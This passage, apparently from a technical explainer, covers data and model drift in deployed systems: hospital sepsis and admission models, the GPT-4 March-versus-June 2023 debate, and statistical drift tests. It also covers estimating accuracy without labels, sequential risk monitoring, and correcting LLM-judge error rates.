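More than one kind of drift could explain these counts. More patients may have been seriously ill, in which case the extra alerts were correct, or the model may have mistaken readings caused by COVID-19 for signs of bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues' study is good evidence that the workload changed, but they did not measure whether the model became less accurate. They add that even correct alerts may have been of limited use, because many hospitals' response procedures assume a bacterial infection.

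### Changes that start inside the organisation

Sometimes the hospital's records change even though its mix of patients doesn't. If a laboratory's results stop reaching the sepsis model, the software may fill the gap with the last known value, so a patient who is getting worse will look stable.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict deaths in hospital from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. They found that a change few people would call a fault made the model worse: the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed at one hospital.

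They measured the effect with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. After BNP testing changed, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After D-dimer testing changed, it fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases. The size of these drops is less certain than an overall average would be, because each figure comes from fewer patients.

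In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. The organisation did not change the models during the study. Declining performance was more strongly associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patient population. Four anonymous systems in one place are a small sample, and the association doesn't prove that the data problems caused the decline.

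The definition of the outcome can also change. The 3.3% sepsis rate in the worked example depends on the Sepsis-3 definition, and another definition would give a different rate for the same patients. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) lists coding conventions and documentation practices among the causes of drift. If a hospital broadens its criteria for sepsis, the model will appear to miss more cases.

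Feedback is harder to correct, because the system's own decisions alter the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent it in 20. The records will show 20 correct alerts instead of 40, so effective treatment makes the model look less accurate. If engineers then retrain the model on those records, it will underestimate the risk that similar patients face without treatment. Subasri and colleagues name feedback loops among the risks of continual updating.

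A lender, like a bank that blocks a suspicious payment, never sees the outcome of the cases it turns away, so next year's training data will contain only people whom this year's model approved. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, accepting some losses to learn whether they repay. A hospital can't so easily run a similar test, because it would have to withhold alerts about patients who may be dying.

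### Do models get worse with age?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested what happens when nobody retrains a model. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, delays at hospital clinics, flight delays and share prices. In each simulated deployment they picked a random start date, trained the model on the preceding year and measured its error on data from a random later date. They expressed the result as

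$$E_{rel}(dT)=\frac{MSE(t_0+dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, *t*₀ is the start date and *dT* is the model's age in days. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

In one study, researchers tested 128 combinations of model and dataset, using only models that predicted well at the start and datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome. Quality still declined over time in 91% of the combinations. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year, but a simple regression model stayed accurate. In some cases, the typical error stayed low while the gap between good and bad predictions widened. The 91% figure includes both mild and severe declines, so it doesn't indicate how much harm to expect.

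Vela and colleagues regard this ageing as a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. The formula for R suggests a narrower reading. A fixed model can't get worse on average while the joint distribution stays the same, so something in the data must have changed, even if a chart of the outcome didn't show it. One of their results fits this reading, since errors on some hospital and airport data followed a yearly cycle although the outcomes showed no seasonal pattern. Their practical warning still holds, because visible drift did little damage to some models, while others got worse even though the chart looked steady.

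Clinical studies from 2026 also report that a model can keep a good AUROC while its predictions become misleading. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a model's predicted probabilities of admission for 100 patients add up to 30 and the hospital admits 22, the forecast is eight beds too high, even if the ranking is perfect.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) describes a model for emergency departments that researchers trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran on data from the next six years. AUROC was 0.860 in the training data and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Performance deteriorated mostly between 2020 and 2022. The initial error is artificially low because it was measured on the training data, but an error of seven beds a day still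 matters to a ward manager.

*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) applied an unchanged 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later rounds of the same US health survey. By 2024 the model's AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but it predicted about 27% more cases than the survey found. Kopanitsa likewise found that calibration drifted in all four hospital systems, often before any detectable change in ranking. A team that tracks only AUROC could therefore miss the problem for years.

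Retraining can help, but one large reported gain calls for caution. Subasri and colleagues report that updating their model whenever the data shifted raised its AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored 0.56 at best, barely better than guessing. Such a low score is hard to reconcile with their finding that the pandemic as a whole caused no detectable shift, although they did detect one in April 2020.

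### What changes in a chatbot

The same formula works for the shop's customer-service assistant if *x* is the customer's message and *f* is the whole assistant, including its tools, its system prompt (the standing instructions the deployer gives the model before each conversation) and its retrieval corpus (the documents the model searches for answers).

| Change | Example at the shop | What has changed |
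|---|---|---|
| New mix of users or questions | After Christmas, most customers ask about returning gifts | The inputs |
| New rules or facts | The shop extends returns from 14 to 21 days | The correct answer to the same question |
| Retrieval corpus | Someone uploads last year's returns policy | The assistant |
| Tool | The order database starts to return dates in another format | The assistant |
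| System prompt | A manager adds an instruction to keep answers short | The assistant |
| Model update | The provider puts a new model behind the same name | The assistant |

The shop makes several of these changes itself, sometimes through people who don't think of them as changes to an AI system. Customers also adapt to the assistant, which an attendee quoted by Rao and colleagues called "interpretive drift". If customers learn that short questions work best, they will ask shorter ones, and the inputs will drift because of the assistant.

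A model update differs from the other changes because the deployer may not know about it. When OpenAI's customers argued in July 2023 about whether GPT-4 had got worse, Willison (2023) suspected that they were just noticing more of its flaws. But he thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story", since developers had to build software on a model that changed every few months without documentation.

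### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The argument grew out of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, models OpenAI has long since replaced. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. The table shows their revised results for GPT-4.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
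| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Multi-step questions, through an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The code results show how much depends on the software that uses the model's output. The June version wrote better code but put formatting marks around it, which broke any program that ran the answer directly. With the agent, formatting hurt the March version instead. The software could not read some of its answers, including correct ones, because they were not in the expected form.

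On the medical questions, accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of the answers changed, so the update corrected some mistakes and introduced others. Random variation doesn't explain all such changes. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion questions between the March and June versions. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

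Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost capability. A model gains its capabilities in pre-training, which is slow and expensive. Developers then adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper and happens often. The first version of the study Narayanan and Kapoor were answering had tested the model only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the two versions were equally bad at the task.

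Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the March version still scored 84% on the combined set. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of the composites in their range are even. The March version may have recognised composites with small factors and guessed at the rest.

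Most of the earlier version's advantage also depended on writing out its reasoning. Without an instruction to think step by step, it scored 59.6%. The June version largely ignored that instruction, and its answers averaged four characters, down from 638. The comparison can't show whether a different prompt would have restored the old performance.

The reply's argument about capability is persuasive for the code results and plausible for the prime-number results. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The size of the measured change depends heavily on the choice of tasks. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers on 21 benchmarks, and most of the shifts it recorded were below 5%, according to Chen and colleagues.

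Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in a model's behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, because prompts and software that worked before may stop working. OpenAI let developers request a dated version of a model, but at that time it kept each one for only a few months, so this postponed the change and gave developers time to prepare for it.

### Harmless and harmful change

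Many changes do no damage. Two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test (for heart muscle damage) in 2015, and Subasri and colleagues detected no shift as a result. Even a large shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect any decision. If a sepsis model alerts at a score of 6, a rise from 1 to 3 in many patients' scores triggers no new alerts, while a smaller rise from 5 to 6 would trigger many.

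Dolin and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether the data have changed from the question of whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount. If M is a measure of performance, *t*₀ and *t*₁ are times before and after deployment, and τ is the largest loss the organisation will tolerate, the change is harmful when

$$M_{t_0}-M_{t_1}>\tau$$

The right M and τ depend on how people use the system. The drift in the hospital-admission model would hardly matter to a doctor identifying which patients are most likely to need a bed, but it would mislead a manager deciding how many beds to open. A hospital that set τ only for the whole population could also miss damage like that in Toronto, much of which fell on particular groups of patients.

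An alarm for changed inputs can sound within hours, but some of the changes it detects will be harmless. An alarm for lost performance is closer to what the hospital cares about, but it usually can't sound until outcomes are known. How sensitive each alarm is should depend partly on how burdensome or risky the response is. A technician can check a sudden rise in missing blood results in a few minutes, so a few false alarms are tolerable, but switching off sepsis alerts across a hospital requires stronger evidence.

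## Can drift be detected without knowing the right answers?

A monitor can detect a change in a system's inputs or outputs without knowing the right answers. It usually can't determine whether accuracy has fallen, because the same change in inputs can occur with better or worse accuracy. To find out, somebody has to label some recent cases with the right answers or make an assumption about what kind of change has happened.

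### Comparing two windows

Most drift monitors compare recent cases (the live window) with cases from a time when the system worked acceptably (the reference window). They measure the distance between the two sets and raise an alarm if that distance passes a threshold.

Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) to check credit-scoring models. An analyst divides the cases into bins, for example by age, and counts the share of each window that falls into each bin. If *p* is a bin's share of the reference window and *q* its share of the live window, the index is

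$$PSI=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when all the shares match, and every mismatch adds to it. Suppose a hospital with a sepsis model sorts its patients into four age groups. The groups were equally large in the reference window, but younger patients have since become more common.

| Age group | Reference share | Live share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
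| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Oldest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out the usual rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 shows no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 shows a small change, and anything higher shows a substantial change. The hospital's index of 0.23 is near the top of the range for a small change.

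The rule ignores the number of cases, and the review cites earlier work that criticises this. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two windows, roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. With ten bins and 100 cases in each window, chance alone therefore pushes the index above 0.34 in about one comparison in twenty. With 10,000 cases in each window, that figure is 0.003. A small clinic that uses the rule will get false alarms, and a large hospital may dismiss a real change.

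The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes sample size into account and needs no bins. For every value *x*, the software calculates the share of each window at or below *x*, written F(x), and finds the largest gap:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_{ref}(x)-F_{live}(x)\right|$$

In the hospital's case, the two youngest groups make up 50% of the reference window and 70% of the live one, so D is at least 0.20. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both windows came from the same distribution. Alarms are commonly set to go off when the p-value falls below 0.05. That takes a gap of about 0.19 with windows of 100 patients, but only about 0.02 with windows of 10,000. At a large hospital, an alarm may therefore mean only that the share of patients under 50 has changed by two percentage points.

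### Images and text

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numeric variable at a time, so it suits a patient's age better than an X-ray or a customer's message. For images and text, engineers usually first convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar items get similar lists. They then compare the two sets of embeddings as a whole.

One way is to train a classifier to tell the reference window from the live window. An engineer labels each reference case 0 and each live case 1, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time. On 400 test cases split equally between the windows, an accuracy above about 54% would be significant at the 5% level. The engineer can also read the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the live window. If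 the shop from the earlier sections ran this test on messages to its customer-service assistant in January, those cases might mostly be about returning gifts.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* used a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to monitor a model that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays. It compared the forest's probabilities using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The p-value was 0.41 for X-rays from the original manufacturer's equipment and below 0.001 for those from another manufacturer's. Switching to emergency department images had a weaker effect, with a p-value of 0.05. The alarms coincided with lower accuracy, which the model showed on all the altered test sets.

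The other common method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a kernel, which is a function *k* that scores how similar two cases are:

$$MMD^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *x* and *x′* are reference cases, *y* and *y′* are live cases, and the bars denote averages over pairs. If the windows are alike, a live case resembles a reference case as much as it resembles another live case, and the result is close to zero.

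Software can judge whether a result is large by shuffling the data. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, took 200 reference X-rays and 200 live ones and calculated an approximation of MMD from their embeddings. They then pooled all 400 and, 999 times, split them at random into two groups of 200 and repeated the calculation. If *b* of the random splits give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + *b*)/1,000. With 19 such splits, it would be 0.02.

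### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

None of these tests uses the right answers, so none can measure harm directly. Suppose the hospital's sepsis model is right for 95% of patients in the youngest group, 90% in each of the middle two and 85% in the oldest. When the groups were equal in size, its overall accuracy was 90.0%. With the new age mix it is

$$0.40\times95+0.30\times90+0.20\times90+0.10\times85=91.5\%$$

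The patients really have changed, and an index of 0.23 is a fair measure of how much, but the model now makes fewer mistakes.

The reverse, a fall in accuracy that drift measures miss, is more dangerous. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 90% of questions correctly on every topic, and a fifth of the questions are about the deadline for returns. The shop then extends the deadline from 14 to 21 days, but nobody updates the assistant. Accuracy falls from 90% to 72% because the assistant still says 14 days. The PSI of its answers is zero because they haven't changed. The PSI of customers' messages is also zero, because customers haven't heard about the extension and ask the same questions in the same proportions.

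### Experiments on chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested label-free monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken by a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. A classifier checked each image for 14 conditions. One monitor applied the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to embeddings of the images, another applied it to the classifier's outputs, and a third combined the two. The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19, after a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC barely changed.

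The labels came from a program that read radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not among the 14 conditions. The stable AUROC shows that the classifier ranked patients for the older conditions about as well as before, but it gives little information about how useful the classifier was for the new patients.

Kore and colleagues then changed the mix of patients artificially, with 4,000 images in each window. Replacing 5% of the live window with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined monitor, but for patients over 65 the share had to reach 30%. They could not explain the difference, which matters because a hospital might assume that a monitor protects all its patients equally.

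Sample size had a large effect on detection. When images of men were added to the live window, 4,000 images were enough to detect a 40% replacement, but with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated a stream of 100 images a day. At that rate, a hospital would need 40 days to fill a window of 4,000.

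Badea and colleagues examined more directly whether alarms correspond to harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and ran them through two classifiers. A monitor on compressed embeddings raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of alteration and classifier, and a monitor on the classifiers' outputs did so in 52%. On unaltered images, both monitors raised false alarms in only one or two of every 30 comparisons, so oversensitivity alone doesn't explain the difference.

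They also changed the embeddings in directions that each classifier's final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places. The embedding monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did. The embedding monitor correctly detected a change in the data, but an engineer who took its alarms as evidence of a worse classifier would have been wrong.

Whether an alarm predicts harm also depends on how harm is measured. For the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes), the best predictor was the average change in the classifier's probabilities, with an error of 0.0068 compared with 0.0148 for a simple baseline. The embedding signals did no better than the baseline on this measure, but one of them was the best predictor of a loss of AUROC.

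Both classifiers had fallen short of the minimum quality the researchers set in advance, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714 against a target of 0.75. The researchers disclosed that they had kept them anyway, and repeated the experiment with two other models that reached 0.765 and 0.772. The embedding monitor again raised an alarm at all six changes that left the outputs unchanged, but it missed all six designed to change them. The output monitor caught the four larger ones. A hospital with the resources for both monitors has good reason to run both. Because the changes were artificial, the alarm rates are a poor guide to what a hospital would see in practice.

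Label-free monitoring can still be useful when labels are available. Kore and colleagues point out that a hospital may check a fixed sample of patients each month and fail to notice that the sample no longer resembles its current patients. Suppose a model raises false alerts for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the monthly sample is 90% men because the hospital's patients used to be 90% men. The false-alert rate in the sample is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients are now 90% women, the true rate is 18.8%, and a simple test on the patients' sex would reveal the problem.

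### Why accuracy can't be read off unlabelled data

A better test would not remove the difficulty. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a team can't work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on live data unless the team's assumptions leave only one possible relation between live inputs and right answers. This holds even if the team has perfect knowledge of the live inputs and of the reference data, including the right answers for the reference data.

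An example with a single blood test shows why. In the reference window, 200 of every 1,000 patients have a disease. The test is positive for 160 of them and for 80 of the 800 healthy patients, a total of 240 positive results. A model that predicts disease whenever the test is positive is right for 880 patients. Later, 450 of every 1,000 results are positive, and at least three explanations could account for the increase.

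| What happened | Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | Correct predictions, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: a patient with a given result is as likely to be ill as before | 329 | 821 |
| Label shift: the disease is more common, and the test works as before | 500 | 850 |
| Concept drift: a new virus turns the test positive in healthy people | 200 | 670 |

The hospital's unlabelled data are identical in all three rows, so collecting more of them would measure the 45% more precisely but would not help anyone tell which row applies. Garg and colleagues use a similar comparison of covariate shift and label shift to show that any method that is right about one will be wrong about the other.

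The proof shows that no method works for every kind of change. A hospital can still use an estimate, but it needs a reason to believe the assumption behind it. For example, if laboratory staff know that a new virus is interfering with the test, the hospital can reject the first two rows without labelling anyone.

### Estimates that depend on an assumption

Importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift, gives more weight to labelled reference cases of the kinds that have become more common. In the sepsis example, the youngest group has a weight of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 and the oldest a weight of 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. The weighted accuracy is 91.5%, as in the earlier calculation, which was also an importance-weighted estimate. The estimate is correct only if the model is still right for 95% of the youngest patients and 85% of the oldest.

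The method also requires every kind of live case to appear in the reference window. If the hospital opens a children's ward and the reference window contains no children, the analyst has no similar cases to reweight. For label shift, the analyst can weight by outcome instead of input.

Confidence-based methods estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. The simplest uses the average confidence, so a model that is 90% confident on average should be right 90% of the time. This works only if the model is calibrated on the live data, and Garg and colleagues note that neural networks calibrated on one population rarely stay calibrated on another.

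Garg and colleagues propose a more robust version, average thresholded confidence. If the model is right on 90% of labelled reference cases, an engineer finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 84% of live cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 84%. The model's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated on live data, but the share of live cases above the threshold must still match the share the model gets right.

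These methods were tested on image and text datasets with known right answers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after the models were calibrated on reference data.

| Live data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Newly collected or artistic images (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
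| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| New kinds of living things | 26.1 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
| New kinds of non-living objects | 29.9 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes were the same as in training but contained unfamiliar kinds, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. An estimate that is off by 18 points is nearly useless for deciding whether to withdraw a model. The new method was still the best of those tested, and its errors on the first three datasets would be acceptable for many purposes. But a deployer seldom knows in advance which row its own change will resemble.

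None of these methods would detect the shop's outdated refund rule. The messages are the same and the assistant is as confident as before, so all of them would report an accuracy of about 90%.

### How many labels are enough?

Labels remove the need for these assumptions, and a team often needs fewer than it might expect. Suppose a model was right 95% of the time at launch and the hospital wants to know if accuracy falls to 92%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (known as the test's power) of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of randomly chosen cases it must label is approximately

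$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.95\times0.05}+0.842\sqrt{0.92\times0.08}}{0.95-0.92}\right)^2\approx383$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. If a doctor needs two minutes for each case, 383 labels take about 13 hours.

Detecting a smaller change takes many more labels, about 3,100 for a fall from 95% to 94%. The figure of 383 also applies only if the 95% is known exactly. If the hospital has to estimate it from a sample at launch, it needs about 830 labels then and another 830 later. For the same assurance about a group that makes up 5% of patients, it needs a random sample of about 7,700 people to include 383 from that group.

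Labels may also arrive late, so a lender can measure only how well its model worked a year ago. The first labels to arrive are unrepresentative, because a borrower who defaults in the third month gets a label before one who will repay in full. An analyst who uses the labels received so far will therefore overestimate the default rate, unless they compare the loans with others of the same age.

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to answer their two questions, whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen, using formal hypothesis tests with known error rates. A hospital would test performance only after finding a change in the data and, if performance had fallen, would look for the patients most affected. They propose a separate test of whether current performance meets a fixed minimum, which is closer to what a regulator might require.

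They prefer this to a model that continually updates itself mainly because such updates also need frequent labels, can follow random noise, and leave no stable version to audit. Dolin and colleagues include a concept drift test that needs labels in the first stage. A hospital that ran only the label-free tests in that stage and waited for an alarm before labelling anything would miss the kind of failure in the refund example. It can avoid this by labelling a small random sample every month, whatever the other tests show.

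Dolin and colleagues list several ways to get more use from limited labels. A hospital can use a surrogate outcome that arrives earlier, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, though the link between the two may itself drift. It can also use active labelling, in which software selects the cases whose labels would be most informative. They cite work by Li and colleagues showing that a two-sample test can remain valid when software selects the cases. A plain average over those cases would be misleading, however, because if doctors label only the patients for whom the model's predictions are least certain, the model will look worse than it is.

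Another option is to correct many cheap labels with a few reliable ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model supply synthetic labels and use a small set of true labels to measure that model's bias. Suppose a language model grades 10,000 of the shop assistant's answers and marks 6% as wrong. Staff check another 200, chosen at random, and find 10% wrong, while the language model marks 7% of the same 200 as wrong. The corrected estimate is

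$$6\%+(10\%-7\%)=9\%$$

This estimate is right on average, however bad the grader is. A good grader makes it more precise than an estimate from the 200 labels alone, but a poor one adds little precision and can even reduce it. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels.

### Testing every day

A 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. If a hospital runs an independent test every day for 30 days and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

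$$1-0.95^{30}\approx79\%$$

Most hospitals would also monitor more than one quantity. A hospital running 50 daily tests at the 5% level could expect two or three false alarms a day. Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated testing. That casts little doubt on a change as large as the pandemic, but a hospital that ran the same monitor for years would have to deal with the false alarms.

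The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the tests. With 30 tests, each gets about 0.17% and needs about 840 labels, instead of 383, to detect a fall from 95% to 92%. The hospital must also decide in advance how many tests it will run, which is awkward for a system with no planned end date.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, offer a test that a team can check after every new label for as long as it likes. From labelled data collected before release, software calculates an upper bound *U* on the model's original error rate. As live labels arrive, it keeps recalculating a lower bound *L* on the live error rate, wide enough to hold at all times at once. With a tolerance ε, it raises an alarm when

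$$L_t>U+\varepsilon$$

If the error rate never rises by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a level the team chooses, such as 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of drift, but it requires a bounded measure of error and independent cases.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although this arguably troubles a human reader least. The test rightly raised few alarms for the other distortions, whereas a test for any change in the images could have raised an alarm for all of them.

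The method can miss increases in error just above the tolerance. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 labelled cases from before release, *U* was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With the same margin, a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of five points, *L* would have to pass 17.5% to trigger an alarm. A rise to 17% would exceed the tolerance but would probably never trigger one, however many live labels arrived. More labelled cases from before release would narrow the margin.

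A more serious weakness is that when the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since release. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 300 days and then jumps to 20%. The average won't reach 15% for another 300 days. To react sooner, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur and the team can control only how rare they are. If each daily test has a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for the first false alarm is at least 1,000 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that a related method detects larger rises in the error rate sooner, on average.

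Two later methods reduce the number of labels such tests need. Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to their corrected estimates and report earlier detection than with true labels alone. Their method needs some true labels in every round but assumes nothing about the quality of the synthetic ones. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses no live labels and relies on a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Its limit on false alarms holds only if those estimates meet a condition that Zhang and colleagues consider difficult to check.

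Badea and colleagues built a simplified version of this label-free approach, but their error-estimating models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in errors between images, and the resulting monitor predicted harm poorly. They caution that this was not a fair test of the original method, because a better error model might do well. But a hospital would have to label some live cases to find out whether its own error model was good enough.

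## How is the quality of chatbots and agents checked while they are in use?

A sepsis alert can be checked against the doctors' eventual diagnosis, but a chatbot's answer seldom has such a clear test. If a customer asks the shop's assistant to help her complain to a courier, many different letters would do, and two good ones might not share a sentence. Some answers contain a fact that can be checked, such as the refund deadline, but even when the fact is right, the answer can be rude, confusing or far too long. Software that compares an answer's wording with a reference answer doesn't help much, because it would rate "you have 30 days" as almost identical to "you have 14 days".

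Teams therefore combine several substitutes. One of them is a model judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs.

| Method | What the shop would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | Ask the same questions every night and check the answers | Covers only what someone thought to ask |
| Model judge | Have a language model grade a sample of the day's conversations | The judge makes mistakes of its own |
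| Human review | Have staff grade a smaller sample | Slow and expensive |
| User ratings and behaviour | Count thumbs-down clicks, repeated questions and requests for a human | Customers often can't tell that an answer is wrong |
| A/B test | Give a random 5% of customers a new version and compare the two groups | Measures only what the shop chose to measure |

Results from fixed prompts are the easiest to interpret, because the questions stay the same and any change beyond random variation must come from the assistant. But detecting small changes takes many prompts. To detect a fall from 80% to 77% correct, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the shop would need about 2,300 prompts for each version. It would need fewer if it compared the versions question by question. An A/B test instead gives each version to a different group of real customers during the same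 week, so a sale or a holiday affects both groups equally.

Model judges are popular because they are cheap. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that a strong judge costs $0.00156 per short item and a weak one costs an eighth of that. At that price, grading all of the shop's 5,000 daily conversations with the strong judge would cost about $8, or somewhat more if they are long. Staff would need 83 hours to grade them.

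### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the shop's judge catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If θ is the true failure rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-flag rate, the share of answers the judge flags is, in the form that *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses,

$$p=f+(c-f)\,\theta$$

When the true failure rate is 1%, the judge flags 5.85% of answers. This is almost six times the true rate because the judge mistakenly flags some of the many good answers.

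Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models:

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{c-f}$$

The correction turns 5.85% back into 1%, but only if the shop knows *f* precisely. If the false-flag rate is really 5.5%, the corrected failure rate is about 0.4%. At 6%, it is negative, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem in a study of whether recommended products exist in a shop's catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

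More labels make the estimate more precise, but measuring rare failures takes a great many. If staff estimate the 5% from 1,000 good answers and the judge grades 10,000 live ones, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points around the 1%. To narrow the margin to half a point, staff would have to label about 10,000 good answers, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of live ones. If they graded a random sample by hand instead, about 1,500 answers would be enough for the same half-point margin.

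The judge is still useful for finding failures. About 15 of every 100 answers it flags would be wrong, compared with one in 100 picked at random, so staff would find far more mistakes per hour by reading the flagged answers. The shop could also reuse the judge's measured error rates next month, but it would have to repeat a purely manual check.

Researchers disagree about whether that reuse is safe. Lee and colleagues show that the correction holds for a new mix of answers as long as the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition on judges' grades of two models' answers to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. He measured judge quality as *c* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen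 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

The shop could make the same error after a model update. Suppose the true failure rate rises from 5% to 7%, but the new model writes more persuasively and the judge now catches only 60% of its mistakes. The share of answers the judge flags falls from 9.25% to 8.85%. If the shop corrects that share using the judge's old error rates, it estimates a failure rate of about 4.5% and wrongly concludes that the model has improved. The shop therefore needs new labels after every update, which removes much of the saving.

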